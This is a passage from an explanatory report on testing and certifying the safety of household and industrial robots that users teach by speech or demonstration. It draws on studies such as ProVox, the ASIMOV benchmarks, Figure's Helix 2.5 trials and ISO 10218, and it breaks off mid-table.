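Other systems let people teach new actions by speaking. Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025), in *ProVox*, used a robot arm that helps to pack lunch bags. It starts with a few basic functions, such as going to an object, picking it up and opening the gripper, and a language model turns each request into a short program made from them. Suppose the user says "pack the Rice Krispies in the lunchbox" and the robot has no function for packing. The user spells the job out: pick up the treat, go to the bag, let go. The software replaces the treat with a placeholder and stores a new function:

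pack(obj): pickup(obj); goto(LUNCH_BAG); release()

The language model gives the function a name and a short description, and the user can now say "pack the Skittles". The user taught the function with a cereal treat, but it accepts any object on the robot's list, which in another kitchen might include a bread knife.

To see how much people differ, Grannen and colleagues showed 26 participants the same 26-second video of an arm putting a bottle of lotion, a pen and some candy into a bag. Each participant had 20 minutes to get the robot to reproduce it with as few instructions as possible. They worked on a screen, where they typed a goal and assembled functions from a drop-down menu, so the results contain no speech-recognition errors. The participants taught 39 different behaviours under 33 names. Five of them chose the name "pack", and those five behaviours broke down into three different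 sequences of steps. (A caption in the same paper has all five different.)

A maker therefore could not list all taught behaviours in advance, even for one short task that everybody had watched. A list of names would mislead, because a test of "pack" in one house is no evidence about what "pack" means in another. A list of sequences would soon become too long. If a user could apply each of five basic steps to any of ten objects, there would be 50 possible steps and 125,000 sequences of three.

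The maker can test the basic functions, because every taught behaviour consists of them. Such testing is valuable, but it does not show whether a combination of functions is safe. Picking up a kettle, moving to the high chair and opening the gripper may each be safe alone, but they are unsafe in that order.

### What users think they have taught

If the maker cannot predict the result, perhaps the user can, since the user chose the words, though the evidence for this is more limited. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 21 people to program a robot by speaking and by sketching its route on a tablet, with no robot present. A user might say "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draw a line from the garage to the kitchen. The software then worked out that the robot must first grab the groceries in the garage, and that they belong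 in the kitchen cabinets.

Participants relied heavily on the list of program steps to see how the software had interpreted their words, and six wanted to redo a program after reading the list. Eleven welcomed the steps that the software had filled in, while 13 felt that these reduced their control (four people said both). Four participants thought it was their own job to make the room match the robot's assumptions, for instance by checking that there was a container where the robot was meant to find one, but a maker could hardly count on every owner to do this.

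Stored facts are harder to check than program steps because users normally don't see them. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a robot learns about a person's belongings through smart glasses. The robot receives the wearer's view and asks questions such as "What do you usually drink from this cup?" If the wearer answers "I only use this cup for water", a language model turns the sentence into a record that links the person, that particular cup and water, and keeps the word "only". If the wearer later makes an explicit correction, the system changes the record.

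Eighteen people tidied three sets of five objects in a laboratory furnished as a home. In one round they decided what to tell the robot, in another it questioned them while they tidied, and in a third it questioned them afterwards. Participants rated the effort of working out what information the robot still needed on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.67 when they decided what to tell it, 2.72 when it asked questions during the task, and 2.87 when it asked them afterwards. Eleven of the 18 liked questions during the task best.

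Hu and colleagues measured how burdensome the teaching felt. They did not test whether the robot had stored the right thing or whether participants knew what it had stored, and participants never saw the robot use what they had taught it. In interviews, however, one participant, told only that the robot had remembered an answer, complained, "What did you remember? I don't know what you remembered." Another could not tell whether the things the robot had not asked about were unimportant or whether it had overlooked them. Hu and colleagues recommend that the robot repeat the stored fact, including the object and qualifiers such as "usually", and that users be able to inspect, correct and delete it later.

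For *Train your robot in AR*, Belardinelli, Wang and colleagues (2025) left augmented-reality glasses in an office lobby at the Honda Research Institute in Germany for about 13 weeks. Anyone at the institute could put them on, without supervision, and see a virtual kitchen and a virtual robot on the table. Users showed the robot how to do a task, such as heating milk in the microwave, and it announced what it had learnt. It then asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the microwave could also heat cola, and used the answers to extend the skill to whole categories of food. Afterwards people could look at a food item, tell the robot to "make it hot", and watch it try.

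The robot carried out 23.4% of such requests in full. It found no plan for 56.4% because it had not generalised far enough, and for 11.7% it found a plan but could not finish it. The paper gives the total as 84 requests, but 94 fits its percentages and its average of 4.7 requests per person among the 20 people who made any. In 19 cases, someone asked for a result that they had neither demonstrated nor answered a question about, presumably because they assumed the robot had worked it out from related lessons. The robot found a plan for only six of these. It could also surprise people when it succeeded, for example by heating bread in the microwave after someone had shown it the toaster.

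The 33 people whose answers Belardinelli and colleagues analysed rated their understanding of the robot slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and those who felt they understood it better also trusted it more. Neither rating correlated significantly with how much the robot had learnt from them. A sample of 33 could miss a moderate correlation, and how much the robot learnt is only a rough proxy for how accurately a person understands it. Still, users' feeling that they understand the robot seems to be poor evidence that they can predict what it will do. The participants were also staff and doctoral students at a research institute, who should find such a robot easier to understand than most households would.

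### Correct movements, wrong object or wrong time

Researchers use the term semantic safety for protection against hazards that depend on what objects are and what has already happened. For example, a robot could fill a glass with drain cleaner without spilling any, or bring a woman her tablets an hour after her daughter gave her the same dose. Limits on speed and distance would allow both movements.

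Speech makes these hazards more likely because so much of it depends on context, with phrases such as "my cup", "the usual" and "after dinner". A teacher can introduce a hazard even by answering truthfully. In Belardinelli and colleagues' study, a participant noted that a microwave can be used to heat an egg, but that they would not recommend it and the robot had only asked whether it was possible. An egg heated in its shell can burst. The teaching score shown to participants counted a microwaved egg as correct for the robot to learn.

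The best-known tests of semantic safety are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. In the first version, a model answers questions about whether something is safe or desirable. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines the score as the share of yes-or-no answers that match human judgement. On the questions based on injuries reported by hospitals, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, both long since superseded, scored about 90%, compared with 49% for guessing, according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

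*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the second version, which tests several forms of input and the limits of particular robot bodies. Models did worse with images and video than with text, did not reliably keep to limits on what a given robot should lift or reach, and were typically less accurate when they were small or had little time to compute. Each of these weaknesses matters in a kitchen, where a robot has to see through a camera that a pan is about to tip and respond in time, within the limits of its own arm.

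In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a task and passes commands to a second model that moves the robot, along with a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the benchmark as a test of whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, judges correctly whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and let it resume only once the area was clear. Hansen and Xu present the comparisons as charts and leave the ASIMOV-Agentic results to a separate technical report.

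In a reported timing test, the model had to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Stopping a second late could make a nearly full cup overflow.

These improvements are real, but a household cannot use them to estimate its own risk. A benchmark compares a model with what people generally consider safe, and much of what matters at home is particular to that home. General questions do not cover the fact that one family keeps weedkiller in a lemonade bottle, or that one of the children is allergic to nuts. A model with a high score would probably act sensibly on such facts if it had them, but that depends on the household teaching them and on the stored record being correct.

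Safety engineers also need a different measure from the percentage of correct answers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* says AI systems could meet IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1, standards that grade safety functions by how reliably they must work, once the gaps close. *ARC* (2026), a preprint that promotes its own certification scheme, raises an objection that holds regardless of the scheme's merits: ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model under test conditions and does not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

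Good judgement in the planning model also does not guarantee safe execution. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites simulated tests in which robot policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out that model's intended uses, Google DeepMind tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, including in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. This restriction arguably covers a robot working at a kitchen stove.

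### Limits no user can change, and settings each user may

A maker has to decide which parts of the robot's behaviour to leave open to teaching. The maker can test fixed limits before the sale, and they hold whatever the owner says. In the ProVox experiments, the arm's controller had a contact-force threshold of 40 newtons, and the system had two emergency stops in hardware and two in software. None of these depended on what the user meant by "pack". Fixed limits also protect people who never taught the robot anything, such as a visitor or a crawling child. And they don't rely on the robot understanding what it is told, which matters when a system like TAACo oversteps in 9% of cases.

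The case for settings is that people want different things, often for good reasons. The five people in Patel and Chernova's interviews agreed little more than they would have by chance (an average kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). One trusted the robot to follow a recipe and mix a birthday cake, and another insisted on doing it personally. If the maker banned every robot from the stove, the person who feared a fire would lose nothing, but the one who dislikes cooking would lose much of the help they wanted. The ban might even leave somebody who is unsteady on their feet to do the cooking when the robot could do it more safely.

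A maker can include hazards of meaning among the fixed limits, with rules such as "never give anyone the wrong medicine" or "never carry boiling water past a child", but such a limit is only as reliable as the model that applies it. The first ASIMOV study gave models written "constitutions", sets of rules to judge by. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.6% with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and 90.86% with a set of rules by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.03% with the Three Laws. Newer models would very likely do better, but stopping users from editing a rule still doesn't ensure that the robot obeys it.

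Some semantic limits can be made firmer by not relying on the robot to interpret what the user says. ProVox's functions accept only objects on a list, so if the maker omits the stove from the list, no taught function can have the stove as its target, however the user phrases the request. The maker can check this before selling the robot. The list would not prevent the gripper from brushing a stove knob on its way to a pan, or the robot from mistaking a bottle of drain cleaner for water. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* proposes layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese because none is a perfect barrier.

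A reasonable compromise is to let users add prohibitions but never remove the maker's. ProVox shows and speaks each plan it proposes, then waits for a yes, and this approach could cover many of the remaining cases. But added prohibitions can also cause harm. A ban on speaking at night would silence an oven reminder like the one in the Robot House, so the maker would also have to prevent users from disabling such reminders.

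None of these experiments tested how a robot handles conflicting instructions from people in the same home. TAACo trains a separate model for each person, which leaves open what the robot should do when one partner has banned it from the stove and the other tells it to start the soup. The robot could follow the stricter instruction wherever someone might get hurt, but its software would first have to recognise the danger.

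## Tasks taught by demonstration to a learned controller

The arm that packed lunch bags in the ProVox experiments could only combine functions its developers had written, so the developers could test each one in advance. An owner who teaches by demonstration doesn't need such functions, and nobody can identify a step in the resulting policy, such as "let go of the pan", to test separately.

### From recordings to a policy

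While an owner guides the robot, by hand or by remote control, as it carries a full pan to the table, the software repeatedly records an observation o and the action a that the robot took next. The observation is made up of camera images, joint positions and a sentence naming the task. For example, in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) had people steer a robot arm by moving a second arm whose movements it copied, while cameras filmed the scene at 30 frames a second.

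Imitation learning then minimises the average of the loss L(π(o), a), which measures how far the policy's action π(o) is from the demonstrator's action a. Kumar and colleagues' software did much the same with velocities.

A few minutes of recordings are too little to train a large network from scratch, so the maker supplies a pretrained vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a network trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings from many robots. The owner's demonstrations only fine-tune it. Several of the experiments below use π0.5, a model from the US company Physical Intelligence.

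Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, set out how π0.5 learns from a recording. The training program takes a short run of recorded actions a, draws random noise ω and mixes the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

aᵗ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

The network f receives this mixture aᵗ with the observation o and learns to predict ω − a, the difference between the noise and the real actions. The main part of its loss is the squared error ‖(ω − a) − f(aᵗ, o)‖². When the robot is operating, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a usable movement remains.

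Because the starting noise is random, the same policy can do the same job in different ways. In *KnowDemo* (2026), a robot that had learned to put away two pieces of fruit varied which one it started with, and a robot closing a microwave pushed the door at different points. This flexibility is useful, but it makes testing harder, because a robot that carries the pan well clear of the high chair in one run might pass closer in the next, even if nothing in the kitchen has moved.

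### How a small error grows

Training measures the policy's errors only in situations that occurred in the demonstrations. In use, the robot's own actions determine which situations it encounters. If the gripper stops a centimetre to the left of where it stopped in any demonstration, the next camera image differs slightly from all the recorded ones. The next action is then a little less reliable, and the robot may drift further from what was demonstrated.

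A rough calculation shows how much recovering from errors can matter. If a task takes 30 seconds and the policy makes ten decisions a second, then T = 300. In situations like the demonstrated ones, assume the policy makes a wrong decision with probability ε = 0.001. A robot that always got back on course at once would make 0.3 wrong decisions per run on average. In the worst case, the robot never gets back on course and every decision after the first wrong one is also wrong. The average is then about 41, just under the bound of εT(T + 1)/2, or 45. Doubling the task's length in this worst case nearly quadruples the number of wrong decisions. Real robots fall somewhere between the two cases.

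The policy also doesn't use new images for every movement. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the network produced 50 actions at a time, and the robot carried out 25 of them before taking in new images. At 30 to 50 actions a second, those 25 actions take 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. If a toddler stepped in front of the arm during that time, the policy would not react until the next images, so a separate safety function would have to stop the arm any sooner.

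A teacher could help by showing the robot how to recover, for instance by starting some demonstrations from a bad position, but teachers commonly keep only clean demonstrations. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) used 100 demonstrations each of picking up, placing and pushing household objects, after discarding those that failed a quality check. The training data deliberately included no collisions, displaced objects or changes of instruction, because the study was testing a method for recovering from such events. A careful owner would probably also delete an attempt in which a pan slipped, even though it might be the only recording of what to do when that happens.

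### What a few demonstrations achieve

Teaching a robot in an ordinary home became practical a few years ago. *On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, 2023) describes Dobb-E, a system that learns a chore after a person demonstrates it for about five minutes using a cheap grabbing stick with an iPhone attached. The software then takes 15 minutes to adapt a network that the researchers had trained on 13 hours of similar recordings from 22 homes. They tried the system on 109 tasks in ten homes in and around New York, and the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts. Like nearly all figures in this field, that one measures how often the robot finished the job.

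More recent systems attempt longer tasks. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) taught a robot to put a sponge or a towel into a cabinet and close it, using 20 demonstrations for each of five ways of doing so. With objects from the demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 75% of trials with sponges and 55% with towels. With new objects, the rates were 65% and 55%, compared with 55% and 30% for another model.

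How well a lesson works depends heavily on the model that receives it. *LM-X* (2026) compared three models given the same demonstrations of seven tasks, including arranging tableware and inserting a part precisely, with 20 trials of each task. The paper's own model succeeded in 73.5% of trials on average, and the other two in 50.7% and 36.4%. A maker who replaces the model in an update therefore cannot assume that the owner's existing recordings will still produce the same behaviour.

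Twenty trials also give only a rough estimate of how often a robot will succeed. *KnowDemo* reports success rates of 50–70% on three real tasks, after training on demonstrations that software had generated in simulation from videos of people. A robot that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The pattern of failures is more useful to a safety engineer. The robot failed when something hid the object it needed, or when the microwave or drawer cabinet was far from its positions in the demonstrations. Both can happen in a home, where people leave cereal boxes in front of things and move the furniture.

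### Thirty unfamiliar homes

A maker can run much larger tests on the policies it trains itself. In September 2026 the US company Figure published trials of Helix 2.5, the neural network behind its humanoid robot. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the trials.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) relays Figure's description of the method. Figure trained a network on Index, its dataset of human behaviour, then fine-tuned it for three chores with data from places other than the 30 homes where the robot worked. In each home, the robot worked on the sofas and beds already there, and handled toys, towels and bedding that Figure had kept out of the fine-tuning data. Each chore had one fixed policy for all 30 homes. For comparison, Figure trained otherwise identical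 policies without Index. Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) copies the counts from Figure's chart.

| Chore | What counted as success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket, at most 3 minutes each | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13–15 toys in a basket, at most 1 minute each | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
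| Making a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the last figure, though 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

These are the company's own results, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that independent reviewers have not yet checked them. The test design is still good, because Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, gave no credit for partly finished chores, and did not use results from the test homes to choose the policies. Figure also avoids strong claims about reliability, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports its caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

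Helix 02, the previous version, relied on data from the places where the robot would work. Helix 2.5 matched its performance on the same chore with half as much fine-tuning data, all of it collected elsewhere. This matters for safety assurance because, if a robot needs no training in the customer's home, the customer gets the same policy that the maker tested. Owners would also have fewer chores to teach if makers could release more of them this way.

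The 56% result is hard to interpret as evidence of safety because Figure counted a run as a failure if a person had to step in for safety reasons, but also if one toy stayed on the floor. A robot could fail most of its runs harmlessly, or finish making a bed but knock over a lamp in the process. To support a safety claim, a maker would have to define harmful events and count them separately. The homes were also rented, so presumably no family was around the robot during the runs.

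### How many clean trials a maker needs

Suppose a maker does count harmful events and sees none in n trials. If each trial has the same probability p of harm, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Sixty clean trials show only that the rate of harm is probably below about 5%. The maker needs about 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one in 10,000. If one trial causes harm, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the maker needs about 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

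Even if none of Helix 2.5's 140 bed-making runs hurt anybody, the rule would give an upper bound of 3/140, or about 2%, on the chance of injury per run. The trials would therefore not rule out that a robot making one bed every morning could injure somebody nearly eight times a year.

The independence assumption is also a problem because Figure's 420 runs took place in only 30 homes. If a hazard depends on the home, such as a glass table beside the sofa or a step in a doorway, repeating the chore in the same room adds little information. For such hazards, n is closer to 30, and the trials cannot rule out that the robot is dangerous in about 10% of homes.

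A maker could nevertheless run 30,000 trials of one policy. At 12 minutes each, the time Figure allows for four towels, the trials would take 6,000 hours, or 15 working weeks with ten robots. This is expensive, but the maker has to do it only once per policy, and the result covers every robot that runs the policy in similar conditions.

### Fifty thousand policies that nobody tested

Testing every policy this way becomes impractical when owners teach the robots. Suppose a maker sells robots to 10,000 homes and each household teaches five tasks. The fleet then runs 50,000 policies that did not exist during the maker's trials. Testing each policy 30,000 times would take 1.5 billion trials. Even 60 trials per policy would take 3 million in total, and a harm rate of up to 5% would still be possible for each policy.

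An owner who watches the robot carry soup without spilling on 20 evenings has some evidence that it is safe, but can only be 95% confident that it spills less than about 14% of the time. Those evenings also don't show how the robot handles conditions that didn't occur, such as a schoolbag left on the floor.

Bharadhwaj proposed an audit for learned robot behaviour that has the same problem. People watch the trained robot perform each task and mark every stretch of movement as acceptable or not. The robot is then sold with a sheet listing the share marked acceptable for each task, so buyers can see where to use it and where to avoid it. The sheet does not cover tasks that an owner teaches later. The household could in theory audit those tasks itself, but Bharadhwaj admits that people cannot practically watch a robot in training for hours or days.

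### Certifying the teaching process

A maker could reply that it can test the process that produces the policies instead of testing every policy. The process would include the robot, the underlying model, the instructions for owners, the training program and any automatic checks at the end of a lesson. The maker would recruit a sample of users, let them teach tasks at home, and test the resulting policies.

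Testing a sample of taught policies is statistically sound if the maker is clear about what it has sampled. Suppose 300 users each teach one task, the maker runs each policy 60 times, and nobody is harmed in any of the 18,000 runs. The sample size is 300, because the maker is sampling policies, not runs. The maker can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of taught policies would cause harm within 60 runs. In a fleet with 50,000 policies, up to 500 might therefore cause harm within 60 runs, which a task done once a day reaches in two months.

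To bring the 500 down to five, the maker would need a clean sample of 30,000 taught policies, over half as many as the whole fleet will have. It could save effort by running each policy only once, which would bound the average risk at one in 10,000 per run. But a few policies could be much more dangerous than the average. If one policy in a thousand hurt somebody in one run in ten and the rest were harmless, the average would still be one in 10,000, and 50 households would have a dangerous robot.

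The sample also has to resemble the fleet, which is hard to arrange. People who volunteer for a trial may be more patient than the average buyer, and they know that somebody will look at their work. They may also teach tamer tasks. Grannen and colleagues' participants taught many different behaviours from one short video, and a home offers far more to choose from. A task that one household in 5,000 would think of, such as holding a ladder, would probably not occur among 300 users.

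The process must also stay the same after certification. The *LM-X* comparison suggests that a new underlying model would be a new process, so the maker would have to repeat the sampling with every major update. Failures may also not be independent. If a flaw in the training program affects all policies that involve glass, an update could make thousands of them dangerous at once. And the conditions in each home have to remain roughly as they were in the test, but they change as children grow and people buy heavier pans.

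With these assumptions stated, process certification is worth doing. It is good at finding common mistakes. If 5% of users make the same dangerous error, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them with about 95% probability. Certification is also much more convincing if the maker limits what owners can teach. For a robot that only handles cloth, 300 users would cover most of what people do with cloth, provided the robot reliably refuses to learn anything else. For arbitrary household tasks, the certificate would describe the average customer's lesson and provide little evidence about any particular one.

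### What a lesson changes besides the task

Fine-tuning a robot on a new task can damage abilities that the lesson didn't involve, because it changes the numbers in a network that the robot also uses for other tasks. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The discussion so far has assumed that a lesson adds a task and changes nothing else.

Garg and colleagues found that fine-tuning π0.5 on a two-armed robot made the robot better at grasping objects but worse at following instructions. Before fine-tuning, the robot reached for the cube it was told to pick up in 80% of trials, but it never grasped one because its grippers and cameras differed slightly from those in the model's original training. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of picking things up largely fixed the grip, and the robot then succeeded in 65% of trials. However, it might take the green cube when told to pick up the purple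 one.

After the lesson in picking things up, the model also lost the motion of putting them down. On tasks that required both, the original model had moved towards the right container in 25% of trials, though it never completed the task. The demonstrations ended with the object in the gripper, but nobody had taught the robot to stop placing things.

The loss was clearer in a simulation, because the robot could initially do the earlier tasks well. Its success rate on ten of them fell from 90.8% to 16.6% after it was fine-tuned on new tasks such as stacking two blocks.

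Zhu and colleagues found much the same on real arms when they taught tasks in sequence, as a household would. Policies each trained on just one of five one-armed tasks averaged 86.9 out of 100, with partial credit for steps completed. A single policy that learned all five in succession averaged 31.4. It scored 85 on the latest task but zero on the second.

Neither experiment measured injuries or the loss of a safety behaviour, so applying their results to safety is an inference, though a fairly direct one. If a maker has tested that the robot obeys "not that bottle", and fine-tuning makes the robot worse at identifying which object a sentence refers to, the test result may no longer hold for the robot in the owner's kitchen. The owner would have no reason to suspect this, since the new task works.

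Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large pretrained models keep most of their skills, especially if training repeats even a few old examples. Zhu and colleagues object that such results come from simulated tasks that resemble one another and may have been part of the models' original training. Their own results on physical robots seem closer to what would happen in a home, but the five tasks in each sequence were unusually different from one another.

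The method of fine-tuning also matters. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained a vision-language model only on robot movements, and the model's score on a test of recognizing objects in pictures fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. The test asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. The model had therefore probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost the ability to recognize objects. *Actions as Language* (2025) avoided most of the damage by describing movements in a form closer to ordinary language and by training only a small set of added numbers, which leaves the original network nearly unchanged. Over 800 trials on real robots support that result.

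Repeating old examples during each new lesson also helps a great deal. With this method, Zhu and colleagues' policies averaged 97.2 after five tasks, and keeping 2% of the old demonstrations was enough to prevent a net loss. But they had 300 to 500 demonstrations per task. A family that records 30 would keep less than one at that rate, so a home robot would have to save a much larger share. Garg and colleagues, like most buyers of a model, had no access to the original training data. They let the original model attempt familiar tasks on their robot and mixed recordings of those attempts into the lesson. In the simulation, this raised success on the ten old tasks from 16.6% to 70.6%. A maker who had certified the robot at 90.8% would still have to explain the difference.

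The maker can best protect the released policies by leaving them unchanged and storing each lesson as a separate copy or add-on, much as Figure used a separate policy for each chore. The robot would then still fold towels as it did in the maker's tests. The taught policy could still have lost earlier skills, so the maker should rerun a fixed set of old tests on it after every lesson, at least in simulation. Anything that must never fail, such as stopping for a person, should not depend on parameters that a lesson can change.

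### Poor and malicious demonstrations

Imitation learning treats every recorded movement as correct. If an owner always reaches across a lit burner because the salt is on the other side, the robot learns to do the same. The policy reproduces whatever the recordings have in common, so a habit like this is worse than an occasional slip, which a few good demonstrations may outweigh. The owner may not know about the habit, and it might be harmless for a person, who feels the heat and pulls back.

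Research teams deal with poor recordings by removing them. Garg and colleagues discarded attempts in which the robot never went near the right object, wedged a gripper against the rim of a laundry basket, or got its arm stuck inside. In a home, software could check whether the robot approached the right object, because the task names it. Checking for unsafe contact needs a person who can recognise it and is willing to discard a recording that otherwise worked. An owner who has just spent ten minutes teaching a robot will be tempted to keep every recording that ended with the laundry in the basket.

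A person can also deliberately teach a robot to do harm. The teacher might be a resentful relative, a visitor with access to the controls, or a stranger whose lesson the owner downloaded. Clean trials offer little protection against this, because the bound of 3/n holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which the robot will work. Someone who wants to hide a harmful behaviour can tie it to a situation that the tester is unlikely to try, and even a thousand clean trials would then be no evidence that the behaviour is absent.

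Makers can reduce this risk by designing the robot to accept teaching only from people the owner has approved, record who taught what and when, and store each lesson separately so that the owner can delete it. A buyer of a second-hand robot should be able to erase all taught behaviour in one step. These precautions would not stop an approved user from deliberately teaching the robot something harmful, so the maker has to rely on limits that the policy cannot override, such as a safety filter that caps the arm's speed near people whatever the lesson contained.

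## A collaborative arm with motion limits that hold for any taught task

Factories already use limits that a taught task cannot override. Suppose a worker guides an industrial arm by hand from a tray of metal brackets to a colleague's bench and saves the movement. The arm's ordinary controller then repeats the movement all day. A separate safety system, with its own certificate, measures the arm's position and speed and stops it at a set limit. The worker can teach a new route in ten minutes, but the employer keeps the safety settings locked. The maker can test the safety system before delivery without knowing what the arm will be taught, which answers part of Eder and colleagues' objection to assessing only finished tasks.

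### Safety functions in ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the international standard for industrial arms. Part 1 covers the robot as sold, and Part 2 covers the robot once it is installed for a job. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025. The new Part 2 incorporated the content of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, according to the foreword in its Slovak printing, ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025).

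Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared Part 1 with its 2011 edition. The chapter on design and risk reduction is now about three times as long, and it includes several safety functions that the old edition lacked. These functions matter most for a taught arm:

| Safety function | What it does while a taught program runs |
|---|---|
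| Protective stop | Halts the arm when a device such as a laser scanner detects a person |
| Speed limit monitoring | Checks that the arm stays below a set speed, and triggers a stop if it doesn't |
| Software limits on movement | Keep the arm inside a set part of its reach |
| Force limiting | Slows or halts the arm when its sensors measure too much force |
| Limits on stopping time and distance | Restrict the arm to movements from which it can stop soon enough |
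| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows the arm as a person approaches and halts it before they touch |

The standard also sets how reliable each safety function must be, using the performance levels of ISO 13849-1, which run from a to e. At level d, a function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average, and at level b less than once in 100,000 hours. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 requires level b for very weak robots, with an arm of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. All other robots need level d. An engineer can estimate these failure rates from the components and their wiring, so the maker doesn't need the tens of thousands of trials that a neural network would require.

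Part 2 also sets default levels, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee. The defaults are level d for the protective stop and level c for the emergency stop, though a designer may depart from them after a fuller risk assessment. The EU listed both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so a maker who follows them is now presumed under EU machinery law to meet the legal requirements they cover.

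The arm has stricter limits during teaching than during the work that follows. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety agency, cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal operation. In one of its examples, an arm moved unexpectedly and struck the worker programming it. The manual therefore limits the arm to 250 mm/s during teaching. The worker also holds a three-position switch, and the arm can move only while the switch is in the middle position.

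The arm may replay the saved movement faster than it moved during the lesson. At twice the speed it has four times the kinetic energy, so a movement that felt harmless under the worker's hand could cause injury when replayed.

### Limits on force, and the effect of a heavier load

Force limiting allows the arm to touch a person but restricts how hard. Control software can apply it as a cap on speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains. The calculation treats a part of the body as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing the spring until it pushes back with the highest permitted force F stores an energy of F²/2k. A collision at relative speed v can transfer at most ½μv², where μ combines the effective mass of the robot, m_r, with that of the body part, m_h:

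1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(kμ)

For example, if the force limit is 100 N, the stiffness is 25,000 N/m, the robot's effective mass is 5 kg and the body part's is 20 kg, then μ is 4 kg and the speed cap is 0.32 m/s. If the worker then teaches the arm to carry heavy castings that raise its effective mass to 20 kg, μ becomes 10 kg and the cap should fall to 0.2 m/s. Unless someone updates the setting, the safety system will permit a speed nearly 60% too high.

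The area of contact matters as well. IBF Solutions explains that Part 2 limits both force, mainly for broad contacts such as a padded arm, and pressure, which matters most for sharp edges. A push of 50 N spread over 10 cm² produces 5 N/cm². The same push through an edge that touches only 0.05 cm² of skin produces 1,000 N/cm², but the arm's force sensors measure the same force in both cases.

The standard also distinguishes between pushing a body part aside and clamping it against something, because a clamped hand cannot move away. A new route that passes close to a vice can turn a push into a clamp. OSHA therefore wants the force or pressure of each expected contact measured and compared with the limit for that part of the body before the factory accepts the robot. Its manual states that the arm must not strike sensitive areas such as the face or throat, so a route taught at chest height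 may be unsuitable for a colleague who works sitting down.

### How far away a person must be

Speed and separation monitoring is meant to stop the arm before anyone can touch it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the distance that ISO/TS 15066 required:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks before the arm has stopped. S_r is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. The other terms are allowances: C for how far a person can reach into the protected area before the sensor detects them, Z_d for error in the person's measured position, and Z_r for error in the robot's. The 2025 edition covers the separation distance in its own annex, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard.

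Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 0.5 m/s. The safety system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.3 s.

| Movement | Calculation | Distance |
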